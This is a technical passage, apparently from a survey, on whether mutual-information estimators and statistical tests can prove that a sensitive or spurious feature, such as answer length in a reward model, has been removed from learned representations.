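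### Faint leaks and rare leaks

Mutual information is an average over all inputs, so very different leaks can have the same value. Suppose the two groups are equally common and Z reveals S completely on a random 1% of inputs and nothing on the rest. The mutual information between Z and S is then 0.01 × 0.693 = 0.0069 nats. It is also 0.0069 nats if Z is instead a single bit that matches S with probability 55.9% on every input.

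The faint leak allows a parity gap of 0.118, close to the Pinsker limit. The rare leak allows a gap of only 0.01, because the gap, like mutual information, is an average. But on the 1% of inputs where Z reveals S, a model can base its decisions entirely on S. Among 100,000 loan applicants, a lender could reject all 500 identified members of one group, accept all 500 identified members of the other, and treat the remaining 99,000 alike.

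A rare leak can matter for a reward model even on average. The parity bound applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a score passes a threshold. If all scores lie within a range of width B, the average scores of long and short answers differ by at most B times the total variation distance. But Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range, so a model could add 100 points to long answers in a random 1% of cases, raising their average by one point, while its score contained at most 0.0069 nats of information about length. A policy trained on those scores might also learn to produce the rewarded cases far more often than 1% of the time.

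Security researchers have objected to mutual information on similar grounds. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example by Smith in which two systems leak information about a random 80-bit password. The first publishes the whole password one time in eight and otherwise publishes a fixed value. The second always publishes the first 11 bits. The first leaks 7.0 nats and the second 7.6, so the first is safer as measured by mutual information. But an attacker can guess the password with probability at least 1/8 under the first system and only 2⁻⁶⁹ under the second.

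### Worst-case measures

Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can multiply an adversary's chance of correctly guessing S, or anything else that Z reveals only through S:

L(S→Z) = ln Σ_z max_s P(z|s)

For a binary S, the sum equals 1 plus the total variation distance. Maximal leakage therefore limits the parity gap to e^L − 1, with no square root and no dependence on the groups' sizes. It takes the worst case over what the adversary wants to guess, but it still averages over outputs, so the rare leak has a maximal leakage of only ln 1.01, or about 0.010 nats. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume a designer can tolerate a complete disclosure if it is improbable enough.

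Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, consider that assumption too weak for fields such as healthcare. They measure each output z separately, by the largest factor by which seeing it raises the probability of any value of S:

ℓ(S→z) = ln max_s [P(s|z) / P(s)]

A developer can then require ℓ to stay below some ε for every output, or for all but a fraction δ of them. Later processing can break the looser requirement, even though it can't increase mutual information. For example, a later stage might merge a few very revealing outputs with harmless ones, so that more than a fraction δ of the results exceed ε.

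Local differential privacy is stricter still. Applied to S, it requires every output to be almost equally likely in each group, within a factor of e^ε:

P(z|s) ≤ e^ε P(z|s′) for all z, s and s′

ε-local differential privacy limits the total variation distance to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026) extend this result in *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy*. The constraint also limits how much any individual output can reveal about S. With ε = 0.2, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, and no output can raise a 50% guess about S above 55%.

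| Measure | Faint leak (55.9% match on every input) | Rare leak (S revealed on 1% of inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, nats | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Largest parity gap | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| Maximal leakage, nats | 0.111 | 0.010 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage of the worst output, nats | 0.111 | 0.693 |
| Local differential privacy, smallest ε | 0.24 | Infinite |

Only the last two measures rate the rare leak as more serious. Local differential privacy can also overstate a leak, because ε is infinite whenever some output is possible for one value of the secret and impossible for another. Grosse and colleagues compare two ways of releasing a secret with four possible values. One publishes the secret itself. The other publishes one of four labels at random, except that each value of the secret rules out one label. Both have an infinite ε, although the second reveals far less.

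The main drawback is that Z becomes less useful. A developer can meet the requirement for S by adding enough noise to make the encoder's outputs similar for any two inputs, but those inputs may differ in quality as well as length. With ε = 0.2, a classifier using Z would approve an excellent answer and a terrible one at rates no more than 0.1 apart. In practice, organisations often choose a much larger ε. Saeidian and colleagues cite an analysis of Apple's use of local differential privacy that found a total ε of up to 16 per day, which permits probability ratios of almost nine million.

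Protecting S alone would sacrifice less, but the developer would have to know how likely even the rarest outputs are in each group. A leak that affects one input in a million would probably not appear in a test of 100,000 inputs.

### The exact promise

Suppose a population has two equally common groups and the true value of I(Z;S) is at most v. Then every classifier that reads Z, and has no other source of information about S, has a parity gap of at most √(2v) on that population. The bound holds for classifiers of any size, including ones nobody has built and ones whose owners want to discriminate.

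Gupta and colleagues argue that a small I(Z;S) also rules out some bad-faith ways of equalising approval rates, because a consumer who cannot tell the groups apart cannot select qualified people from one group and random people from the other. That is true of the consumer, but the encoder could already have replaced one group's qualifications with random draws from the same distribution, leaving I(Z;S) at zero.

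The guarantee also depends on the mix of inputs. If a reward model gives an extra point to long answers on technical prompts and to short answers on casual prompts, the point is independent of length only when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. On technical prompts alone, the point always reveals whether the answer is long. Measuring zero mutual information on the even mix therefore doesn't protect a company that uses the model only for technical questions.

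Finally, v has to be an upper bound on the true mutual information, but developers only have estimates of it. The square root magnifies estimation errors near zero. For example, if the estimate is 0.001 nats and the true value is 0.011, the largest possible gap is 0.15 instead of the 0.045 calculated from the estimate.

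## How accurate are estimates of mutual information?

A parity guarantee requires an upper bound on I(Z;S), but most estimators target a lower bound because researchers built them mainly to train representations that retain information. The best-known upper bound, CLUB, holds only under a condition that its users cannot check.

The oldest way to estimate mutual information from samples is to divide the possible values into cells and count the samples in each cell. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains that this fails because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten dimensions with ten cells each already make ten billion cells. Traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions, and a language model's hidden state has thousands. Most recent methods therefore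 train a neural network to estimate mutual information.

### Lower bounds

The Barber-Agakov bound replaces the unknown probability P(s|z) with a probe's prediction q(s|z):

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) + E[ln q(S|Z)]

The second term is the negative of the probe's average logarithmic loss. The bound holds for every q, and it falls short of the true value by the average divergence of q(s|z) from P(s|z). For the bit that matches S 90% of the time, the true value is 0.37 nats. A probe that predicts a match with a probability of 70% yields a bound of 0.25 nats.

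This bound suits a binary S, because H(S) depends only on the sizes of the two groups. When S is something like an image, its entropy is usually unknown. Other estimators avoid the entropy by comparing matched pairs, in which Z and S come from the same example, with shuffled pairs, which combine Z from one example with S from another. Shuffling makes Z and S independent, so I(Z;S) is the divergence between the two kinds of pair. A network called the critic gives each pair a score T(z,s). The Donsker-Varadhan bound is

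I(Z;S) ≥ E_matched[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

The bound is exact when T is the natural logarithm of a pair's frequency among matched pairs divided by its frequency among shuffled pairs, plus any constant. For the 90% bit, that ratio is 1.8 when Z and S agree and 0.2 when they differ. With the constant set to zero, the first term is 0.37 and the second is ln 1 = 0.

The estimator in *MINE* (2018) trains the critic to maximise this expression, using sample averages in place of exact ones. The logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, so MINE subtracts too little and its estimate tends to be too high. Poole, Ozair and colleagues therefore conclude in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

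The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the outer logarithm:

I(Z;S) ≥ E_matched[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

A sample estimate of the right-hand side is correct on average if the critic is fixed in advance, but the bound is looser than Donsker-Varadhan for most critics. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a continuous family of bounds from Donsker-Varadhan, the tightest, to NWJ, the loosest.

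A critic trained on the same sample used for the estimate is not "fixed in advance". When Abdelaleem and colleagues trained critics on small samples, estimates on the training data rose past the true value with no visible change in the curve, while estimates on held-out data collapsed.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), also known as InfoNCE, turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic f, whose scores are positive, sees one z and K candidate values of s, of which only s₁ is the true partner:

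I(Z;S) ≥ E[ ln ( f(z,s₁) / ((1/K) Σ_j f(z,s_j)) ) ]

Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information. Its estimates vary little from batch to batch, but they cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of candidates, because the sum in the denominator includes the true partner's score. With 64 candidates, the limit is 4.16 nats.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed SMILE, which limits the influence of extreme scores:

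E_matched[T] − ln E_shuffled[clip(e^T, e^(−τ), e^τ)]

The clip function replaces any value outside the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ with the nearest end of that range. This makes the estimate steadier, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because clipping the largest values can make the subtracted term too small and so the estimate too high. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021) add in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* that the estimator can be unstable because it clips only the second term.

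### CLUB and the condition behind it

Upper bounds are rarer. One requires a known distribution of Z for each input, as when the encoder adds Gaussian noise of a chosen size. For any fixed distribution r, I(Z;X) is then at most the average divergence of P(z|x) from r(z), and I(Z;S) is at most I(Z;X). But this bound, like the one in Luo and colleagues' first method, also includes useful information.

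Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed a bound that concerns S specifically, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

CLUB = E_matched[ln P(s|z)] − E_shuffled[ln P(s|z)]

The proof compares this with I(Z;S) = E_matched[ln P(s|z)] − E[ln P(s)]. Subtracting gives

CLUB − I(Z;S) = E_s[ ln P(s) − E_z[ln P(s|z)] ]

For each s, P(s) is the average of P(s|z) over all z. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so CLUB is never less than the true mutual information. The two are equal only when Z and S are independent. For the 90% bit, CLUB equals 0.88 nats, which is more than twice the true value and more than the maximum of 0.69 nats that a binary feature can carry.

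This proof uses the true P(s|z), which developers don't know, so they train a network q(s|z) and put its predictions into the formula instead. Cheng and colleagues say that this version is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They prove that it still is one if the pairs that q describes, with z drawn from its true distribution and s from q(s|z), are at least as close to the matched pairs as to the shuffled ones. Closeness is measured by the divergence of each kind of pair from the pairs that q describes.

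The 90% bit shows how the condition can fail. The true mutual information is 0.37 nats in every row below, and only the network's confidence changes.

| Probability the network gives to a match | CLUB with the learned network, nats | Barber-Agakov bound, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

CLUB, which is meant to be an upper bound on mutual information, is lower than the true value when confidence is below about 71.5%. It is zero when the network has learned nothing, so a CLUB value of zero does not show that Z and S are independent.

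Cheng and colleagues also prove that when the condition fails, the error is less than ε, the average divergence of q(s|z) from P(s|z). But the network's logarithmic loss equals H(S|Z) + ε, and a user can observe only the sum. A user who knew ε could subtract it from the loss to get H(S|Z), then subtract that from H(S) to get the mutual information without CLUB.

Training alternates between fitting q to a batch of current representations and adjusting the encoder to reduce the CLUB value. Each adjustment changes P(s|z), so q is always slightly out of date. The encoder can also reduce the value without removing any information, by moving the information into a form from which q has not learned to predict s. Li and colleagues, who use CLUB in a reward model, state that the bound holds for any learned distribution, but Cheng and colleagues' theorem does not support that claim.

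Cheng and colleagues tested the learned version of CLUB on 20-dimensional Gaussian data with between 2 and 10 nats of mutual information. Its estimates were above the true values and had the lowest bias of the methods tested. But when they used CLUB to remove information from representations, they measured the resulting classifiers' accuracy, not how much information remained. In a test on handwritten digits, the best CLUB variant had an error rate of 1.06%, compared with 1.17% for MINE.

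### How much information a sample can establish

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to all lower bounds. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the number it returns is, with probability at least 96%, no larger than

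2 ln N + 5

A million samples can therefore establish at most about 33 nats. To establish 100 nats, a procedure would need more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof replaces the distribution with one that carries less information but produces similar samples. For discrete variables, I(X;Y) cannot exceed the entropy of X, so any lower bound on the information is also a lower bound on that entropy. When X has an enormous number of possible values, the proof orders them from most to least probable, keeps the probabilities of the first 50N² unchanged, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next 50N². The altered variable has at most 100N² possible values, so its entropy is at most ln(100N²), or 2 ln N + 4.6.

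In a sample of N, values from beyond the first 50N² will probably not appear twice, either before or after the change, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem. The pattern of repeats, which is the sample's evidence about entropy, therefore looks the same in both cases. A valid procedure must usually return no more than 2 ln N + 4.6 for the altered variable. Since the two variables can't be distinguished from the sample, the same limit must usually hold for the original. The result extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the highest value obtainable by dividing them into cells.

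This contradicted a theorem in *MINE* that the required number of samples grows only polynomially with M, the largest absolute score the critic can give. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average using the range of the values averaged. The proof used the range of the critic's score T, but the second term of the Donsker-Varadhan bound averages e^T. If T runs from −10 to 10, e^T runs from almost 0 to about 22,000. With this correction, the required number of samples grows exponentially with M. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later proved error bounds for MINE that also account for the network's limited size, but those bounds require assumptions about the distributions.

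Song and Ermon found a related problem with the variance of MINE and NWJ. Let r be the ratio of a pair's probability among matched pairs to its probability among shuffled pairs. Even a perfect critic has to estimate the average of r over n shuffled pairs. The true average is 1, and the variance of a single r is

E_shuffled[r²] − 1 = E_matched[r] − 1 ≥ e^I − 1

The last step holds because the logarithm of the average of r is at least the average of ln r, which is the mutual information I. The variance of an NWJ estimate is therefore at least (e^I − 1)/n, and the same holds for MINE when n is large. With 10 nats of mutual information and batches of 64 samples, the variance is at least about 344, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18.5 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat would require batches of at least 22,000 samples.

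Trained critics can have less variance than a perfect one, at the cost of more bias. Song and Ermon measured both on 20-dimensional Gaussian data with batches of 64:

| True information, nats | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of NWJ | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.36 | 16.5 | 99.0 |
| Variance of SMILE (τ = 5) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Bias of CPC, nats | 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.31 | 4.00 | 5.89 |

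CPC is biased because its estimates cannot exceed 4.16 nats, so it underestimates a true value of 10 nats by at least 5.84 nats.

### When the feature has only two values

These limits matter little for an invariance constraint on a binary feature. If S records sex, or whether an answer is longer than the median, I(Z;S) cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With just 50 samples, 2 ln N + 5 is 12.8. The ceiling of CPC is far above ln 2 at any ordinary batch size, and e^I − 1 is at most 1. McAllester and Stratos's result therefore does not show that this kind of leakage is impossible to measure.

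Making a lower bound on mutual information small does not show that the true value is small. A lower bound is reliable for someone maximising information, because if it reaches 3 nats, the true value is at least 3. But an encoder trained to minimise the bound can do so either by discarding information about S or by storing it in a form the critic does not detect. In the earlier example of two bits that reveal S only when compared, a critic that scores each bit separately cannot raise the Donsker-Varadhan bound above zero, although I(Z;S) is 0.69 nats. For continuous representations, no finite sample gives a useful upper bound that is valid for every distribution.

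A lower bound can still reveal a leak. For example, a bit that matches S 57% of the time carries 0.0098 nats of information about S. If a probe outputs the correct probabilities, the Barber-Agakov estimate has a standard error of 0.0014 nats on 10,000 new examples, so the leak is clear. On 400 examples, the standard error is 0.007 nats, and the result could easily be due to chance.

The noise is a bigger problem during training, when the penalty is estimated from one batch at a time. Song and Ermon's formula implies that if the true mutual information is 0.01 nats, an NWJ estimate from 64 shuffled pairs has a standard deviation of at least 0.0125 nats, which is larger than the true value.

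Generative estimators, which model the distributions themselves instead of scoring pairs, have a different weakness. One version fits separate models to the joint distribution, to Z and to S, and then computes

E[ln p(z,s) − ln p(z) − ln p(s)]

When the variables are nearly independent, these terms should almost cancel, but the errors of three separately trained models need not cancel.

Song and Ermon ran three consistency tests on estimators of mutual information, using images of digits and everyday objects for which the true value was unknown. An estimate should be zero when the variables are independent, stay the same when the estimator is given a processed copy of data it already has, and double when the problem is combined with an independent copy of itself.

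No method passed all three tests. The generative estimator nearly always doubled correctly, but it failed the independence test and did poorly on the processing test with one of the two image sets. It therefore did worst when information was low, which is the condition an invariance constraint is meant to create. The methods that score pairs mostly gave zero for independent variables but failed to double when there was a lot of information. In tests with scaled, rotated and shifted digits, the CPC estimate was the same for two copies as for one. Song and Ermon concluded that optimising these estimates may have little to do with optimising mutual information.

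### Tests since 2025

More recent work has identified conditions under which neural estimates are reliable. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of variables that shared 2.77 nats (4 bits) through ten hidden components, then used fixed random networks to turn each variable into a 500-dimensional vector. Estimators came close to the true value with only 256 pairs. When the same 2.77 nats were spread over 500 hidden components, estimates stayed far below the true value even with about 100,000 pairs. Accuracy depended on the number of hidden components, not the number of visible coordinates.

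Their procedure includes checks that earlier estimators lacked. It trains a critic until the critic's estimate on held-out data peaks, and records the training estimate from that point. It repeats this on progressively smaller subsets of the data and with larger critics. If the estimates stop rising as the critic grows and change linearly with the number of subsets, the procedure extrapolates to unlimited data and reports an interval. Otherwise, it reports that estimation failed. On 16,384 pairs of distorted images that shared only the identity of a digit, it gave 2.17 ± 0.08 nats, compared with a true value of about 2.30.

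These intervals are valid only if the extrapolation is right, so they are not certificates. In the same experiments, estimates stayed near zero below a certain sample size, regardless of the critic's size, so a leak could give a stable estimate near zero and pass the checks. For a binary S, the single number P(S=1|Z) contains everything Z reveals about S. But a network still has to learn to compute that number from Z, and an encoder trained against such networks may make this hard.

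*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) compared two nearest-neighbour estimators (KSG and WKL), three that score pairs (MINE, NWJ and CPC) and two versions of the generative method MINDE. It did not test CLUB or SMILE. Some of the data came from formulas with known mutual information between 0 and 10 nats. In other tests, the researchers paired real images by labels or brightness levels whose mutual information they had set in advance.

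They found "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbour methods required the least computation and were the most accurate in low dimensions. MINDE worked best when mutual information was high, but needed more samples. Its accuracy also depended on features of the data unrelated to mutual information. With 64-dimensional variables sharing 128 nats, the conditional version, MINDE-C, estimated about 100 nats when each variable was Gaussian. It estimated only about 50 after the researchers rescaled each coordinate to a uniform distribution, which doesn't change the mutual information.

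The scoring methods failed on raw photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, but were almost exact when a trained image classifier first reduced each photograph to 16 numbers. Foresti and colleagues recommend this kind of compression even for neural estimators. It worked here because the shared information was the class label, which the classifier had learned to preserve. An auditor looking for an unknown trace of S can't be sure that compression will preserve it.

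| Absolute error in nats, compressed CIFAR-10 images | True value 0 | True value 0.5 | True value 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CPC | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J | 4.06 | 4.10 | 6.50 |

MINDE-J, which models both variables jointly, was wrong by 4.06 nats on independent pairs, even though a variable with ten equally common classes can share at most 2.30 nats with any other variable. MINDE-C was wrong by only 0.07 nats, but a true value of 0.07 nats would still allow a parity gap of up to 0.37 between two equally common groups.

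WKL's error equalled the true value at every level tested, as it would if WKL always returned zero. In the first column, it is indistinguishable from the most accurate methods. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence unless the estimator has been shown to detect small leaks of known size. The smallest leak in these image tests was 0.5 nats, which for two equally common groups is equivalent to a bit that identifies the group correctly 95% of the time. Keeping the parity gap below 0.14 requires detecting leaks of 0.01 nats, one-fiftieth of that size.

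## Can a finite sample prove that a feature has been removed?

A finite sample can prove that a representation leaks a feature, but proving that the feature is gone also requires an assumption about the distribution the sample came from, however good the estimator is. This is true even for a binary feature such as "longer than the median", which the ln N limit on lower bounds hardly affects.

To guarantee removal, a developer needs a certificate, which is a distribution-free upper confidence bound on leakage. Distribution-free means that the bound falls below the true leakage with probability at most α, whatever distribution the data came from.

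### Ten billion cells

Suppose Z is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval is divided into 10 billion equal cells, and one coin toss per cell sets S to 0 or 1 for every case in that cell. Anyone with the list of cells and their values can read S from Z without error. The mutual information between Z and S is 0.69 nats, the most a binary feature can carry, and the total variation distance between the S = 0 and S = 1 groups is 1.

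An auditor without the list draws 10,000 cases. These form about 50 million pairs, and each pair has a one in 10 billion chance of sharing a cell, so the chance that any two cases share a cell is about 0.5%. If no two do, every case shows the result of a different coin toss, and the data look exactly as they would if S had nothing to do with Z, so no probe or estimator can find a difference.

An auditor with more data could detect this particular list. A million cases would include about 50 pairs that share a cell, and both cases in each pair would have the same value of S. But with 100 trillion cells, the chance that any two of the million cases share a cell is back to 0.5%, and the auditor doesn't know how many cells there are.

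Suppose we have a 95% upper confidence bound on the total variation distance. The true distance is 1 for every possible list, so the bound can fall below 1 in at most 5% of samples. If Z is independent of S, the samples look the same except in the 0.5% of cases where two points would have shared a cell. The bound can therefore fall below 1 in at most 5.5% of those samples, and finer cells bring this limit down toward 5%. In all the other samples, the bound can't distinguish a representation that is independent of S from one that reveals S completely.

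The example comes from *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020), which uses it to show how estimators of mutual information can fail. The paper considers a feature with K possible values and any estimator that converges to the true mutual information as the sample grows. For any small δ and any large enough sample size, some assignment of values to cells makes the estimate smaller than δ with probability at least 1 − δ, although the true mutual information is ln K, the maximum.

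If S is continuous, the true mutual information between Z and S can exceed the estimate from a finite sample by any amount. Suppose Z copies S almost exactly in one case in two million and is independent of it otherwise. A sample of 10,000 has only a 0.5% chance of containing a copy, but the true mutual information grows without limit as the copies become more exact.

### The general theorem

Hore and Barber prove that the same thing happens with all continuous distributions. If no single value of Z has positive probability in both groups, any distribution-free upper confidence bound on the total variation distance equals 1 with probability at least 1 − α. This holds at any sample size, even if the two groups have identical distributions and Z has only one coordinate. A procedure that ignores the data and returns 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest is valid at the 95% level, and for these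 distributions no valid procedure returns a value below 1 more often.

Their proof replaces the cells with a list of points. Let P and Q be the continuous distributions of Z in the two groups. Suppose we draw N values from P and let P′ be the distribution that picks from this list at random. Q gives the listed values zero probability, so the total variation distance between P′ and Q is 1. A valid bound must therefore return 1 with probability at least 1 − α when the first group's sample comes from P′.

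But n picks from a very long list are almost indistinguishable from n fresh draws from P. They differ only if the same entry is picked twice, and the probability of that is at most n(n − 1)/(2N). For 10,000 picks from 10 billion entries, this is at most 0.5%. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the bound must also return 1 with probability at least 1 − α when the sample comes from P itself.

Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so no stored representation is strictly continuous, but this helps only if Z has few possible values. Hore and Barber cite earlier results for a variable with K values: estimating the total variation distance takes many more than K/ln K samples, and just distinguishing a distance of zero from a fixed positive distance takes on the order of K^(2/3). If Z has two 16-bit coordinates, K is about 4.3 billion, and the two formulas give about 190 million and 2.6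 million samples, leaving out constant factors. For a hidden state with 1,000 such coordinates, K is 2^16,000.

Switching to another measure of dependence does not obviously help either. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) examines which measures obey the data processing inequality and also have an unbiased estimator, one that is right on average at a fixed sample size. Mutual information has no such estimator. If the inequality must also cover processing that changes the number of possible values, the only measure with both properties is one that always equals zero. The lack of an unbiased estimator is a lesser obstacle, since an upper bound doesn't have to be unbiased.

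### Why leakage is easier to prove

An auditor can prove leakage with a single event that is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a finished probe answers "long" for 57% of 5,000 new long answers and for 43% of 5,000 new short ones. By a standard inequality for averages, the true difference is at least 0.115 with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution, and so is the total variation distance between the groups. An upper bound on that distance would have to cover every event at once, including sets of billions of separate cells.

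Permutation tests give a similar guarantee. The auditor measures how strongly Z and S are related, using any statistic, then shuffles the values of S many times and measures again each time. If the original result is among the top 5%, the auditor rejects independence. For any data distribution, this produces false alarms at most 5% of the time, because shuffling S doesn't change the distribution when Z and S are independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short proof.

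The same textbook includes an exercise on the reverse claim, that Z does not completely determine S, which is much weaker than independence. If an auditor's test wrongly supports this claim at most 5% of the time when Z does determine S, then it supports the claim at most 5% of the time for any continuous Z, even pure noise.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a proof that some tests of independence keep their false-alarm rate below α at every sample size and converge on the right answer as the sample grows. With enough data, such a test would detect the ten billion cells. But if the test found no dependence, the auditor could never tell whether the sample was large enough.

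### Independence given the true label

Some developers prefer to require independence only among cases with the same true label Y, because a reward model's score can then still track quality. If Y is continuous, such as a quality rating with many decimal places, an auditor can no longer even prove that leakage exists.

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) consider tests that raise a false alarm with probability at most α for every conditionally independent distribution that has a density. They prove that any such test detects dependence with probability at most α, for every dependent distribution and at every sample size. With α set to 5%, the test is no more likely to detect dependence than one that ignores the data and raises the alarm 5% of the time. The result still holds when all the variables are restricted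 to a bounded range.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two quantities, A and B, that each equal the thirtieth decimal place of a number C plus their own noise. A and B are independent given C, because C already contains everything that A reveals about B. But A and B have a correlation of 0.89, and C seems irrelevant to both. If A is the reward, B is length and C is quality, an auditor who sees the reward rise with length at every level of quality cannot rule out that some unexamined detail of quality explains the relationship.

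Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the list argument also proves this result. Suppose we draw a long list of cases from a distribution in which reward and length are dependent given quality. Every case on the list has a different quality value, so quality fixes both reward and length, making them trivially independent given quality. A valid test can therefore report dependence in at most 5% of samples from the list, and these samples look just like samples from the original distribution.

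Proving that there is no conditional leakage is no easier than proving that there is no unconditional leakage. A bound would also have to hold when quality is independent of all the other variables, and in that case the two problems are the same.

#### When the label has only a few values

If Y has only a few values, such as "good" and "bad", an auditor can split the data by Y and run an ordinary permutation test within each part. Shah and Peters point out that only the conditioning variable, here Y, has to be discrete. If Y is continuous, the theorem still applies, even when the decision is yes-or-no and S is binary.

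The values of Y also have to recur in the sample. An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that a valid test's chance of detecting dependence is at most its false-alarm rate, α, plus the probability that some value of Y appears twice. Suppose an auditor wants to test for independence given the exact prompt and draws 1,000 cases from 100 million equally likely prompts. The chance of a repeat is 0.5%, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects leakage at most 5.5% of the time.

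A discrete label restores only the auditor's ability to detect leakage. If Z is continuous, Hore and Barber's theorem applies separately within the good answers and within the bad ones, so the auditor still can't certify that either group is free of leakage.

#### Why practical tests fail

Common tests of conditional independence predict reward and length separately from quality, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. He, Pogodin and colleagues argue that such tests usually fail because of errors in these predictions, not because of hidden digits. If both predictions are slightly wrong in ways that depend on quality, their errors are correlated, which looks like a link between reward and length.

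In one simulation by He, Pogodin and colleagues, the false-positive rate was 21% when the same coordinates of the conditioning variable determined both the averages and the dependence, and 10% when different coordinates did. The usual target is 5%. More test data makes the problem worse if the prediction models stay fixed, because the spurious link stays the same size while the threshold for detecting a link shrinks. The researchers also prove that a valid and powerful test would exist if the true conditional averages were known, so the only difficulty is estimating them.

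Shah and Peters designed their own test around this requirement. It is valid when the product of the two models' mean squared errors falls faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. An auditor can judge that condition more easily than an assumption about the whole distribution. But the test averages the relation between the errors over all values of quality, so it misses a relation that is positive at some values and equally negative at others. A reward model that favours long answers on some prompts and short ones on others could pass the test.

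If the distribution of S given Y is known, the estimation is unnecessary and valid tests exist at any sample size. A developer who decides by coin flip which answers to reformat knows this distribution for formatting, but nobody knows it for length or flattery in existing answers.

#### Tests that are eventually valid

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the ones Shah and Peters ruled out. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually settles at α or below, but the amount of data needed depends on the distribution. The ordinary t-test for whether an average is zero has the same weakness, yet it detects any nonzero average given enough data. For years, no one knew whether a test of conditional independence could do the same. The proof for such a test in a 2012 paper was wrong, and so was a proof sketch published in 2011.

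Sutherland showed in September 2026 that no such test exists. For any small ε, any eventually valid test detects some dependent distribution at a long-run rate of at most α + ε. This holds even if the dependent distributions must have perfectly smooth densities.

The result is milder than the earlier theorem, because an eventually valid test can still do better than chance. Sutherland constructs one from an estimate of a dependence measure Δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only under conditional independence. The user picks a threshold δ, and the detection rate tends to

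α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ)

With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and a true Δ of 0.02, the test eventually detects the leak 24% of the time. It almost always detects any leak with Δ of at least 0.1. Lowering δ towards zero as data accumulate would catch every leak, but then, for some conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate keeps coming arbitrarily close to 100% as the sample grows. These detection results also hold only eventually, so they give no guarantee to an auditor with a particular sample.

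### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

In practice, encoders are not trained by tossing ten billion coins. A developer could reasonably reply that networks compute fairly smooth functions, so a bound covering only the plausible cases would be enough.

The reply is right that these theorems don't predict what training will produce. But a network would not need to store ten billion coin tosses to behave similarly. Let S be 0 when the sum of the first ten decimal digits of Z is even, and 1 when it is odd. This rule also divides the interval into 10 billion cells, yet it can be stated in one sentence. An auditor who thought of the rule could confirm it with a handful of cases, but there are endless other rules to try. Experience with ordinary networks is also weaker evidence about an encoder trained to defeat a probe.

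#### What smoothness costs

A bound becomes possible once the auditor assumes enough smoothness. Pichler and colleagues assume that Z lies in a known bounded region, here a cube with sides of length 1, and that its density changes by at most L per unit of distance, for a known L. They divide each side into M intervals and estimate the entropy from the number of samples in each cell. If Z has d dimensions and there are N samples, the error is, with probability above 1 − δ, at most

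(Ld/2M) ln(Mη) + √((2/N) ln(2/δ)) ln N + ln(1 + (M^d − 1)/N)

provided that M is large enough, where η depends only on d and L. The first term is the error from treating the density as flat within each cell, the second is random variation between samples, and the third comes from having too few samples per cell. For a binary S, mutual information is the entropy of Z minus the average of its entropies in the two groups, so the assumptions have to hold in each group.

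Both assumptions are necessary, because if either L or the region is unknown, the entropy has no limit and no sample can bound the error. Pichler and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, since the bound is loose. Its third term still shows how the required sample size grows, since N has to exceed the number of cells, M^d.

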